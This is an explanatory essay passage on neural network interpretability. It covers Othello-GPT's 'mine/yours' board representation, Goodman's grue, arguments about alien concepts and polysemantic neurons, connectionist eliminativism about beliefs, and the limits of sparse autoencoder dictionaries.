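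They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which take weighted sums, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the new board. The model apparently used a representation of the board that no weighted sum could read.

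Neel Nanda then noticed that some neurons fired on alternate moves. One seemed to detect white on square D1 and black on E2 on odd moves, and the opposite colours on even moves. This would make sense if the model recorded whether the disc on each square belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model has to predict moves for both sides, as Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*.

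Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested this by relabelling the squares. On odd moves they called black discs "mine" and white discs "yours", and on even moves they swapped the two. Linear probes with the new labels were up to 99.6% accurate, against 75% with the old ones. A probe would score roughly 75% if it recognized the empty squares, just over half the total, and guessed the colours of the rest.

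A little algebra shows why the old labels failed. Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Let r be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A disc is black when t and r are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe computes ut + vr + w, with fixed numbers u, v and w, and answers "black" if the result is positive. To recognize both kinds of black disc it needs

u + v + w > 0 and −u − v + w > 0,

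and adding these gives w > 0. To recognize both kinds of white disc it needs

u − v + w < 0 and −u + v + w < 0,

and adding these gives w < 0. No choice of numbers satisfies all four conditions. Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probe succeeded by finding t and r and combining them itself.

The new labels also describe what the model uses. Nanda and colleagues changed single squares by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, and compared the model's predicted moves with those legal on the altered board. Without the added direction, the model averaged 2.7 errors per position. Adding it reduced this to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 from more elaborate changes based on the nonlinear probe. Some attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier moves, also drew only on one player's moves.

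Later work has extended these findings. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained several other language models on the game, including T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and presented its results as more direct evidence that such models learn the board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), linear representations of the board emerge even in transformers with one layer and one attention head.

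Nanda called the model "alien and unintuitive" until he found the right point of view. The model's concept did differ slightly from the one the researchers had tested for. A black disc that stays where it is counts as "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so "mine" and "yours" group positions differently from "black" and "white". But anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two pairs of labels with a one-line rule, and Othello players already think about "my discs" and "your discs". The failure of a linear probe was therefore poor evidence of an alien concept.

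Nanda and colleagues also imagine a network that models gravity and contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. They suggest that whether to call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance may be "in the eye of the beholder". Distance and squared distance separate exactly the same pairs of objects, so the choice between them is one of code rather than concept, unlike the choice between "black" and "mine", which separate different cases.

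### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a similar concept, "grue", in the 1940s. Given some future time t, an object is "grue" if it is green and somebody observes it before t, or if it is blue and nobody does. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. "Grue" switches between green and blue depending on whether somebody observes the object before t, just as "mine" switches between black and white depending on the move.

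Grue can be defined in one sentence, so it belongs to the easiest grade. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could just as easily define "green" as grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise.

Yet grue seems much stranger than "mine" because of the predictions it leads to. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. If we generalize using "green", we expect emeralds first observed after t to be green, whereas using "grue" leads us to expect blue ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes that learning from examples requires distinguishing projectible predicates, which we can extend to new cases, from non-projectible ones.

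A concept can depend on time and still be suitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* points out that "occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang" depends on time and can appear in good cosmology. "Mine" depends on the move number, but it suits Othello because the rules treat both colours alike, so flipping every disc on the board turns black's legal moves into white's. By contrast, nothing we know about emeralds corresponds to the switch from green to blue in "grue".

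How easily people can translate a concept is therefore separate from how sensibly it generalizes. A network could use a concept that takes one line to state and still draw conclusions from it that no person would. If the concept were like grue, tests on objects observed before t would not distinguish it from an ordinary concept.

Grue also shows that the length of a description depends on the vocabulary one starts with. "Green" is a basic word for us, but someone who grew up with "grue" would have to define it using other words. Chess players say "fork" where a beginner would need a sentence. A concept that people can now describe only at great length might become manageable once they have names for its parts.

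### More sets than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues give two arguments that a network could have concepts with no human counterpart. The first concerns cardinality, the size of sets. Any property of a layer's activations corresponds to the set of possible states that have it. If there are infinitely many states, Cantor's theorem implies that there are too many sets of states to put in a numbered list. Finite descriptions can be put in such a list, starting with the shortest, so some properties must have no finite description.

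Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states, and the argument becomes one about the length of descriptions. Twenty neurons that are each either on or off have 2²⁰ states, or about a million. Specifying an arbitrary set of these states takes about a million bits, one for each state, or about 130,000 characters of ordinary text. Fewer than one in five hundred of these sets have a description at least ten bits shorter.

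But a panel of twenty light switches has just as many states, and nobody thinks it has alien concepts. The argument applies equally to brains, so it gives no reason to expect a greater conceptual gap between people and machines than between two people. Almost all the sets counted are arbitrary collections that no network or brain ever uses, so they are not concepts.

Pierucci and colleagues accept much of this. They say that most sets of states are arbitrary cuts or noise, and that a representation must reliably track something and take part in the computation. They consider it an empirical question whether any trained model has representations beyond human concepts.

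The argument about length also doesn't support the idea of concepts that nobody could describe at all. One of the paper's examples of a finite description is "states in which the refusal direction exceeds threshold t". Researchers could write a similar phrase for any direction they had located, whether or not they knew what it meant, so every xeno-representation they manage to designate has a finite description. More generally, a network's code and weights are a finite description of every distinction it computes. For a large model that description may run to billions of numbers, so the argument still allows for concepts that people can describe only at great length.

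Pierucci and colleagues also cite theorems showing that neural networks of suitable size can approximate a very wide range of functions. The architecture therefore doesn't restrict a network to human categories. The theorems don't cover which functions a network will learn in training, and Pierucci and colleagues expect training on human writing to produce a large overlap with human concepts.

### Halfway between love and a theorem

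The second argument starts from the geometry of activations. If z_A and z_B are the activation vectors for two familiar things, then (1 − α)z_A + αz_B moves in a straight line from the first to the second as α goes from 0 to 1. People have words for points between love and hate, such as affection and indifference, but none for the points between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The model still has a point halfway between them, and Pierucci and colleagues suggest that the model might represent something there that people have no concept for.

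They add that this point would be interesting only if it lay in a stable region, took part in later computation or had systematic effects on the output. They imagine gradually steering a model from love towards the theorem and finding that its descriptions of relationships are increasingly about consistency and limitation.

Two familiar features active at once could produce the same effect. In the earlier example with two neurons, the point halfway between a cat and a car is (0, 0.5), for which the better decoder returns a cat and a car, each at half strength. We can understand a photograph of a faint cat and a faint car without a new concept. If love and the theorem are also features that add together, their midpoint may be close to the state that a novel about a logician's marriage would produce. Steering would then change the output smoothly and repeatably, because one feature would strengthen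 as the other weakened.

A more informative experiment would activate each feature alone at half strength, add the two effects, and compare the total with the effect of the midpoint. A mismatch might mean that some later neuron responds only when both features are present. Even this wouldn't show that the midpoint is an alien concept, because "love and the theorem together" is a combination of familiar concepts. Pierucci and colleagues say that such combinations, such as mermaids and centaurs, are not alien.

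Some representations do not add together in this way. Researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle, for example. The midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday falls inside that circle, so it does not correspond to any day, and perhaps no text ever puts the model in that state. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, drawing on the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, say that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. A state that arises only when researchers steer the model carries no information about the model's ordinary inputs, so it fails the first condition.

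A better candidate would be a feature that responds to many inputs from different fields and that no familiar concept quite fits. Pierucci and colleagues imagine one that responds to a deceptive promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the reading of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. All four involve a mistaken expectation, but the feature might follow a more specific pattern. Researchers could use the rough description to predict which new inputs will activate the feature, then look for what the wrong predictions have in common. If they could state the more specific pattern, the concept would belong to the easiest grade. If people learned to predict the feature from examples but couldn't explain how, the concept would be learnable with practice. For now the feature is hypothetical, like all the xeno-representations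 the paper describes.

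## Why mixed neurons do not show alien thought

Someone who sees the photographs that activate the cat-and-car neuron might conclude that the network thinks in categories no person would use. Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. This neuron responds to cats and to cars.
2. Whatever a neuron responds to makes up one of the network's concepts.
3. People have no concept that takes in cats and cars and leaves out everything else.
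4. Therefore the network has a concept that people lack.

The conclusion does follow, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

### From responses to concepts

The claim that the neuron responds to cats and cars is roughly true, but it comes from a search for the images that activate the neuron most, which may miss things that activate it half as strongly. The generated images for this neuron also included foxes. But many other neurons respond to similarly unrelated things, such as peacocks and vans, or toilet rolls and the faces of one breed of dog, so showing that one list is incomplete doesn't refute the argument.

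The claim about people is true of the concepts they already use, because nobody has a word for cats and cars together, or any reason to want one. But anyone can understand the phrase "cat or car", so if the network did have this concept, it would be among the easiest alien concepts to grasp.

The argument wrongly assumes that a neuron's responses make up a concept. In the earlier example with two neurons, rotating the code turned the second neuron from a cat-and-car detector into a cat detector and left every output the same. If a neuron's responses made up a concept, the rotation would have replaced one of the network's concepts with another without changing anything the network did. But a system uses its concepts, so replacing one with another should change something the system does.

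The premise that each neuron stands for one concept also fails in layers that cannot be freely rotated because each neuron applies a ReLU. Elhage and colleagues found a network that stored ten sparse features in five such neurons. Each feature used a different pair of neurons, so each neuron helped store four features. If each neuron stood for one concept, this network would have five concepts, each covering four unrelated features, and none of them would match any of the ten features it had learned to output separately.

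Neurons with a single clear trigger can also be hard to interpret. In 2023, OpenAI used its model GPT-4 to explain the neurons in GPT-2, an older language model, based on the text that activated them. OpenAI pointed out that a neuron that activates on full stops might indicate that the next word needs a capital letter, or might add one to a count of sentences. The neuron would respond to the same text in both cases, so to tell which it is, we have to find out what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output.

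Some neurons, such as the InceptionV1 neurons that detect fine detail on one side of a patch, do carry a single unfamiliar concept. But researchers have to show this for each neuron, and a list of unrelated things that activate the neuron isn't enough evidence.

### Dog heads and car fronts

Few people seem to have defended in print the argument that mixed neurons show alien thought. Explanations of mixed neurons usually warn against it. AISafety.info, for example, says that the neuron "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it". The clearest defence of a similar argument comes from an online discussion about finding better axes for a network's activations.

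One participant imagined training images in which dog heads and car fronts never appear together. A network could then do perfectly well with one detector that responded to both. The participant wrote that dog heads and car fronts would be "the same thing" to that AI. The network would not have learned to tell them apart, and it would fail on images that contained both.

A critic replied that a later part of the network might still recover whether a dog head or a car front was present, as long as they didn't appear together. The two would then be different things in the network's ontology. The proponent asked how this was possible. If a neuron's activation rises with the amount of dog head or car front in the picture, a later layer can't recover which one raised it unless other neurons carry that information.

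That objection is correct if the neuron's output simply goes up when either feature is present. The critic answered that the output could instead encode both which feature is present and how strong it is. Suppose each feature, when present, has a strength that usually lies between −3 and 3. The neuron could output the strength plus 10 for a dog head, and the strength minus 10 for a car front. An output of 10.7 would then mean a dog head of strength 0.7, and −9.6 would mean a car front of strength 0.4. The next layer only has to check the sign and remove the 10. A few ReLU neurons can do this, because the output almost never falls between −7 and 7.

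The critic knew of no practical network that uses exactly this code, but the example shows that two features can share one neuron and remain distinct without using other neurons.

The proponent then revised the claim to say that such a network would have a concept for which people have no neat, short description, but wouldn't treat dog heads and car fronts as the same thing. The proponent did not object to a single number holding a lot of information. They wanted to find the units in which the network itself computes, even if people found them hard to read.

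This version is harder to dismiss, and whether it is right depends on how later layers use the neuron's output. A hotel might give the fourth room on the third floor the number 304. If the staff always split the number into a floor and a room before they use it, they have the concepts "floor" and "room" and a compact way of writing them. Likewise, if later layers always separate the neuron's output into a dog head or a car front, the network has two ordinary concepts. But if some later step used the combined output directly, in a way that made no sense in terms of dogs or cars, that would support the proponent's view.

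### Does anything later tell them apart?

This suggests a test for any two things that activate the same neuron. If some later computation that affects the output treats them differently, the network keeps them apart and the mixture is in how it encodes them. Otherwise, the network has merged them into one category.

InceptionV1 distinguishes cats from cars. Its training images have separate labels for several kinds of cat and several kinds of car, and it learned to produce them. Whenever it labels one photograph as a tabby and another as a sports car, some later computation has treated the cat and the car differently.

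The mixed neuron's connections can't do this alone. AISafety.info describes two connected neurons that each encode five features. The single weight between them governs all 25 connections between features, so it can't be large for some and small for others. Other neurons have to make the effects differ. In the cat and car example, the second neuron adds 0.25 to the car reading for either photograph, while the first adds −0.75 for a cat and 0.75 for a car. The totals are −0.5 for the cat and 1 for the car.

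Deleting the first neuron removes the difference. The table gives the readings after the ReLU for cat, car and text, in that order. The faint text has a strength of 0.5.

| Photograph of | Both neurons | Second neuron only |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0 |
| Car | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0 |
| Text | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Cat and text | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| Faint text | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 |

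In a network with only the second neuron, a cat and a car both produce an activation of 0.5, so the network represents them identically and no decoder could separate them. The network also can't distinguish a cat beside some text from faint text alone.

The damaged network differs from us in its concepts as well as its code. But the distinction it has lost is one that people draw, and the category it has left is "cat or car". Trained networks can merge things in the same way. Elhage and colleagues saw this happen with features that often occurred together, and an image classifier might treat two species of moss alike if they shared a label. A botanist would find the merged category crude but easy to understand.

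Showing that InceptionV1 separates cats from cars doesn't rule out an additional concept that includes both. A network that tells cats from dogs might also have the concept "pet", just as people do. To find such a concept, researchers would have to look for a later step that responds to cats and cars alike and does something useful with the result. The two-neuron network has no such step, because each of its readings uses both neurons. If we added a unit that read only the second neuron and switched off text-reading software whenever that neuron was positive, the network would use "cat or car" as well as "cat" and "car".

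Showing that a network separates two things is also much easier than showing that it has merged them. One later computation that treats them differently is enough to show separation. To show a merger, researchers have to rule out every route by which the difference could reach the output, including routes that bypass the layer they are studying, so a probe alone can't settle the question.

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a neuron for cars that connects to many polysemantic neurons, including some that appear to be dog detectors. The network already had a clean feature for cars, so the mixing wasn't due to a failure to recognize them. But a network can detect a difference and then discard it, so we also need to check what the layers after the mixed neurons do.

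### Neurons that nobody can describe

Researchers have mostly treated the two explanations as separate. In its work on GPT-2, OpenAI noted that a neuron might have no short description because it represented many distinct concepts, or because it represented a single concept that people don't understand or have no words for. OpenAI didn't treat the first possibility as evidence for the second.

The results didn't favour either one. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, and OpenAI scored how well each explanation predicted the neuron's activity. The vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, which meant that, according to GPT-4, they accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity.

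A neuron could also score low because GPT-4 explained it badly. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, and more capable models wrote explanations that scored higher on average. Scores also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them. So some of the neurons that GPT-4 failed to explain probably had ordinary explanations. Others may have no meaningful pattern, a possibility that *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* also raises.

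There is weak evidence that neurons are hard to explain because of how the network codes features across them. OpenAI's explanations of neurons scored better when it trained the models being explained with different activation functions. An activation function is the rule (such as the ReLU) that turns a neuron's total input into its output. Changing this rule can affect how features line up with neurons, even when the training text stays the same. But it might also change which features the model learns, so the improvement doesn't show that the coding was the only cause.

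### Mixed neurons in the brain

Neurons in animal brains also encode mixtures of variables, which may include both what the animal perceives and what it is about to do. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces the term to a 2013 study by Rigotti and colleagues, who used it for neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions and planning.

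*Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* describes an experiment in which macaques judged the colour of stimuli in one task and the motion of the same stimuli in another. Single prefrontal neurons mixed colour, motion and the monkey's choice, but the three were separable across the whole population of recorded neurons. The two-neuron example shows the same pattern.

*Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports a similar result from a 2024 experiment in which animals decided whether two numbers were the same or different. Some prefrontal neurons responded only to number, some only to the decision, and others to various combinations. Researchers could read the decision from the population along a few directions that didn't depend on which numbers the animal had seen, and the readout also worked for new pairs.

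Mixing can be useful to a brain. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* says that it lets one population code several variables while each interferes very little with the readout of the others. For this to work, the mixing must be nonlinear, meaning that a neuron's response to one variable changes with the value of another. In Othello-GPT, for example, no weighted sum of t (whose turn it is) and r (whether the disc belongs to that player) picks out the black discs. But a neuron whose output was t × r would give +1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one, so a later layer could read the colour directly.

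Neuroscientists disagree about how common nonlinear mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only limited nonlinear mixing in the two brain areas it compared, whereas *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* says that researchers have rarely found linear mixing. The comparison with artificial networks requires only that neurons respond to more than one thing, which they do with either kind of mixing.

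These recordings come from monkeys and other primates, but human prefrontal neurons probably behave the same way. If they do, and a neuron's responses make up a concept, then people have single concepts that cover, say, a colour and a decision to move the left hand. But nobody groups colours with decisions, so people lack these concepts. The argument from mixed neurons to alien concepts would then imply that people have concepts they lack, which is a contradiction.

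The parallel with the brain is inexact. The variables in the monkey experiments all belonged to one task, so a neuron that responded to red only when colour mattered might represent a useful combination of them, whereas cats and cars have no such connection. The recordings therefore count against the general rule that a neuron's responses make up one concept, but they don't explain why InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cats and cars in particular.

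### Could distributed coding mean there are no beliefs?

An older argument in philosophy starts from distributed coding and reaches a more drastic conclusion. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if the best models of human memory are networks of a certain kind, people have no beliefs. Beliefs would be like phlogiston, a substance that chemists once used to explain burning and later decided did not exist. They defended only this conditional claim and took no position on whether human memory works that way.

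They began with two things people ordinarily assume about beliefs. One is that a person can lose a single belief and keep the rest, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten that his car keys are in the refrigerator but remembering everything else. The other is that a person can draw a conclusion from one belief without using another that also supports it. Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. The butler claims to have stayed at the hotel and come back on that train. When Clouseau infers that the butler is lying, he may have used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and we assume that there is a fact about which he used.

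Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network to which these assumptions didn't seem to apply. Network A had 16 input neurons, four hidden neurons and one output. It learned to judge 16 statements true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". It also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set. Network B learned the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many connections, and no particular part of B stored the extra fact. Every judgement used many of the same weights and hidden neurons, so it seemed to make no sense to ask whether one stored fact had played a role and another hadn't.

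These networks stored nothing alien. "Dogs have fur" is an ordinary fact, and the argument concerns only how the network stores it. Still, the reasoning resembles the argument about the cat-and-car neuron. In both, someone looks for familiar items among the network's individual parts, doesn't find them, and concludes that the network doesn't have them.

In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) pointed out that Ramsey and colleagues assumed without argument that a stored fact can affect the network's behaviour only if it occupies a separate, identifiable part. Egan drew a comparison with genetics. Geneticists say that a particular gene causes sickle cell anaemia, and they don't withdraw the claim even if the chemical structures that make up the gene have no single distinct role in biochemistry. Egan held that common sense includes the view that beliefs cause behaviour,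 but no view about how the brain realizes them.

Forster and Saidel challenged the same assumption by building a counterexample. In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (published online in 2008), they described it as the idea that if the nodes and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation they encode must be active too. Egan, who knew of their work before its publication, reported that their simple network could gain or lose a single representation even though its representations were distributed.

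An even smaller network, which is not theirs, shows how this can work. It has two inputs, two weights and one output, the number of legs an animal has. The input (1, 1) stands for a dog and (1, −1) for a bird. With weights of 3 and 1, the output is 3 + 1 = 4 for the dog and 3 − 1 = 2 for the bird. Each weight helps store both facts, but the weights (3, 1) are the sum of (2, 2), which stores the fact about dogs, and (1, −1), which stores the fact about birds.

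When the input is a dog, the bird part contributes 1 − 1 = 0, so the fact about birds doesn't affect the output, even though both of the weights that store it are in use. Subtracting the bird part leaves weights of 2 and 2. The output is still 4 for a dog but is now 0 for a bird, so the network has lost the fact about birds and kept the fact about dogs, even though both weights changed. The separation is exact because the two input patterns are at right angles. If the patterns overlapped, the two facts would interfere with each other to some extent.

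Eliminativists reply that no feature of Forster and Saidel's network is both truly discrete and truly distributed. Someone could raise a similar objection to the dogs and birds example, since (2, 2) and (1, −1) are not physical parts of the network. But they do come and go separately and lie idle on some occasions, as Henry's and Clouseau's beliefs were supposed to. A network with hidden neurons may not divide so neatly, so the example shows only that distributed storage and separate beliefs are compatible.

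Ramsey and colleagues anticipated part of this. They conceded that networks like theirs might contain a hidden code in which each fact was functionally separate, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought their critics had to show that such a code was likely. They also set conditions on what would count. A pattern of activation would not qualify, because it lasts only while the network is processing the relevant input, whereas a person goes on believing that kangaroos are marsupials while thinking about something else.

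Work on language models has since provided some of what Ramsey and colleagues asked for. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes active judgements, which a network would hold in its activations, from standing beliefs, which it would hold in its weights. On his reading, Othello-GPT has something like a judgement about each square of the board, and researchers can change these judgements one at a time. The judgements are separate in the way Ramsey and colleagues wanted, but they are in the activations, where Ramsey and colleagues had ruled out finding beliefs.

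Chalmers discusses standing beliefs using an experiment on the language model GPT-J. Researchers found the layer that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then adjusted it so that the output was "Rome". The change carried over to related questions, and the model's advice for seeing the tower was to fly to Rome. But the input "Rome has a tower called" still didn't produce "the Eiffel Tower". Similar methods also treated "cheese" and its French equivalent, "fromage", separately. Chalmers concludes that the researchers haven't found a robust representation of the fact with this method. A person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome would answer the question in either direction, so Ramsey and colleagues could fairly say that the edit changed a habit of completing sentences rather than a belief.

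Chalmers accepts that "belief" may be too crude a category for AI systems, whose psychology could be quite unlike ours. He still expects us to need notions close to "goal" and "model of the world", because it is hard to explain the behavior of people or AI systems without them.

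## Can the hidden features be recovered, and are they the network's own?

If mixed neurons encode ordinary concepts in compressed form, researchers should be able to undo the compression and list the concepts. Their main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which has produced millions of features with plausible names. But a feature can have a plausible name even if the network itself doesn't use it as a unit.

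### Training a dictionary

A researcher runs a large amount of text through a language model and records the activation vector y at one layer for each token. The autoencoder turns this vector into a list f, with one number for each dictionary entry, and then tries to rebuild the vector from the list:

f = ReLU(Ey + b)

ŷ = Df + c

The encoder E is a table of weights that determines how active each entry is. The decoder D has one column per entry, which is that entry's direction. The lists b and c are constants. Training adjusts all four to reduce the loss

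|y − ŷ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, and the researcher chooses its strength, λ. The language model itself doesn't change.

In the earlier example with two neurons, the ideal dictionary has three entries, pointing along the arrows for cat, car and text. A photograph of a cat then gives f = (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns the original activations, (0.87, 0.5). Entries pointing along the neurons' axes could also reproduce these activations, but they would need activities of 0.87 and 0.5, which total 1.37 instead of 1. The penalty is therefore lower for entries along the arrows.

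The penalty also makes active entries weaker than they should be. If the cat entry has activity f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, every cat comes out at 0.9 of its true strength. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs that try to avoid this. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active entries for each input. BatchTopK keeps an average of k entries per input across a batch, and JumpReLU sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

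### Naming the entries and testing them

Because there are tens of thousands of entries, researchers usually have a language model name them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages that strongly activated an entry and asked for a short description. They then gave a second copy of the model only the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the entry. The second copy classified each passage as activating the entry or not, and its accuracy was the entry's score.

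A high score shows that the description predicts when the entry is active. To test whether the entry affects the model, researchers change its value, decode the altered list into activations and run the rest of the model on them. In one test, they replace some of the entry values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". If the edit changes only the country, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

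### From 512 neurons to 34 million features

Anthropic produced the first well-known dictionary. Its *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer of 512 such neurons into more than 4,000 features. The model was a single-layer transformer, so it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial system.

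In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries with up to 34 million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Some features responded to the same thing in several languages and in images, although the dictionaries' training data was all text. Researchers could use such features to steer the model's behaviour. These results remain some of the best evidence that much of what is hard to read from individual neurons is familiar to people.

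Researchers have since built dictionaries for GPT-4 and several open models, but by 2026 much of the literature had become critical of them. Korznikov and colleagues list a series of disappointing results on practical tasks. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that dictionary entries can themselves be polysemantic or redundant. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a dictionary can function well even when its features are not reproducible.

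### One network, many dictionaries

Training starts from random weights, so one check is to train twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 entries on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed. An algorithm then paired the entries one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. Paulo and Belrose counted an entry as shared if pairing by encoder weights and pairing by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

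Only 42% of the entries were shared. The figure was 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 entries on the larger model Llama 3 8B. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in each still appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared entries had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87, but its closest match in the other dictionary was almost unrelated.

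Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries from different runs overlap less than smaller ones do. This suggests that the runs divide the same material differently. If each run were instead finding a different sample of a list of features too long for any dictionary, larger dictionaries should overlap more, because each would cover more of the list. However, larger dictionaries may also include more rare features, which runs are less likely to share.

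How much the dictionaries disagree depends on the method. Those trained with the older activity penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of entries were shared. Longer training also increased the overlap. But agreement between runs wouldn't prove that the entries are right, since the same training rule could produce the same mistake each time.

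Korznikov and colleagues tested for mistakes by training dictionaries on artificial activations whose true features they knew. The activations represented 3,200 features with 100 neurons, with about 20 features active at a time, and each dictionary had exactly 3,200 entries. When all features were equally common, three of the four dictionary designs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations, yet one of these, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK found 99.9% of them, so the activations contained enough information to recover nearly every feature. When some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in real text, TopK found 43% and the other designs 7–9%, almost all of them common features. All four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation, so no one could have identified the best dictionary from reconstruction alone.

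### Splitting, merging and absorption

Researchers had hoped to find units that resemble prime factors. Sixty is 6 × 10 and also 4 × 15, but both break down into 2, 2, 3 and 5. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further, and they tested whether larger dictionaries approach such a set.

They trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and moved entries from one to another. Some entries in the larger dictionaries were more specific versions of entries in the smaller ones. In Anthropic's earlier work, for example, an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, had split into three entries, including one for letters and one for digits. Other entries were new, which means that small dictionaries are incomplete. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 entries had one for the phrase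 "make sure". The dictionary with 768 entries had no close counterpart, and it made larger errors on text that activated the "make sure" entry.

Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their entries are often compounds. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one dictionary. It broke the entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini could pick the right entry out of five 73% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so much of what makes the Einstein entry specific to Einstein may be missing from its parts.

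The activity penalty helps to explain these compounds. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes by six directions at right angles, each of length 1. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and shape, uses two of them for a blue square, and their total activity is 2. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, uses only "blue square". The sum of the two directions has length √2, so this entry's activity is about 1.41. Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, but the nine-entry dictionary has a lower penalty.

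The same arithmetic has a stranger effect when one feature implies another. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for entries that indicate a word's first letter in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. One entry seemed to mean "starts with S", but it was inactive for the word "short", and an entry for that specific word was active instead. The second entry's direction had a small component along the "starts with S" direction, and the entry was active enough for that component to replace the first entry's missing contribution.

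Deleting the entry for "short" badly damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but deleting it had little effect if the researchers had already removed its "starts with S" component. Part of the letter feature had therefore moved into the word's entry, which the researchers call absorption. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and more often in larger or sparser dictionaries.

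Absorption can make a dictionary entry look like an alien concept. Taken literally, the first entry means "starts with S, but isn't 'short'", a category that no person uses. But the model can still name the first letter of "short", so the exception comes from the dictionary. An entry with an odd boundary is weak evidence of an odd concept unless the network's later steps use the same boundary.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

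A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a dictionary trained on it should not find learned concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several randomized versions and with a control that replaced each word's input vector with new random noise every time the word appeared.

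In many of the settings tested, descriptions of entries from randomized networks scored about as well as descriptions of entries from trained ones. The control scored close to chance. The scores distinguished trained from randomized networks better in small models than in large ones.

One possible explanation follows from the equation for superposition, y = Az. If the text is already a sparse combination of features, and a layer multiplies the activations by an arbitrary table W, the result is Wy = (WA)z, which has new directions but the same list z. A dictionary could then recover familiar features that come from the text, even if the network had learned none of them. Heap and colleagues show that the idea is plausible in small simulations but leave open whether it accounts for their main result.

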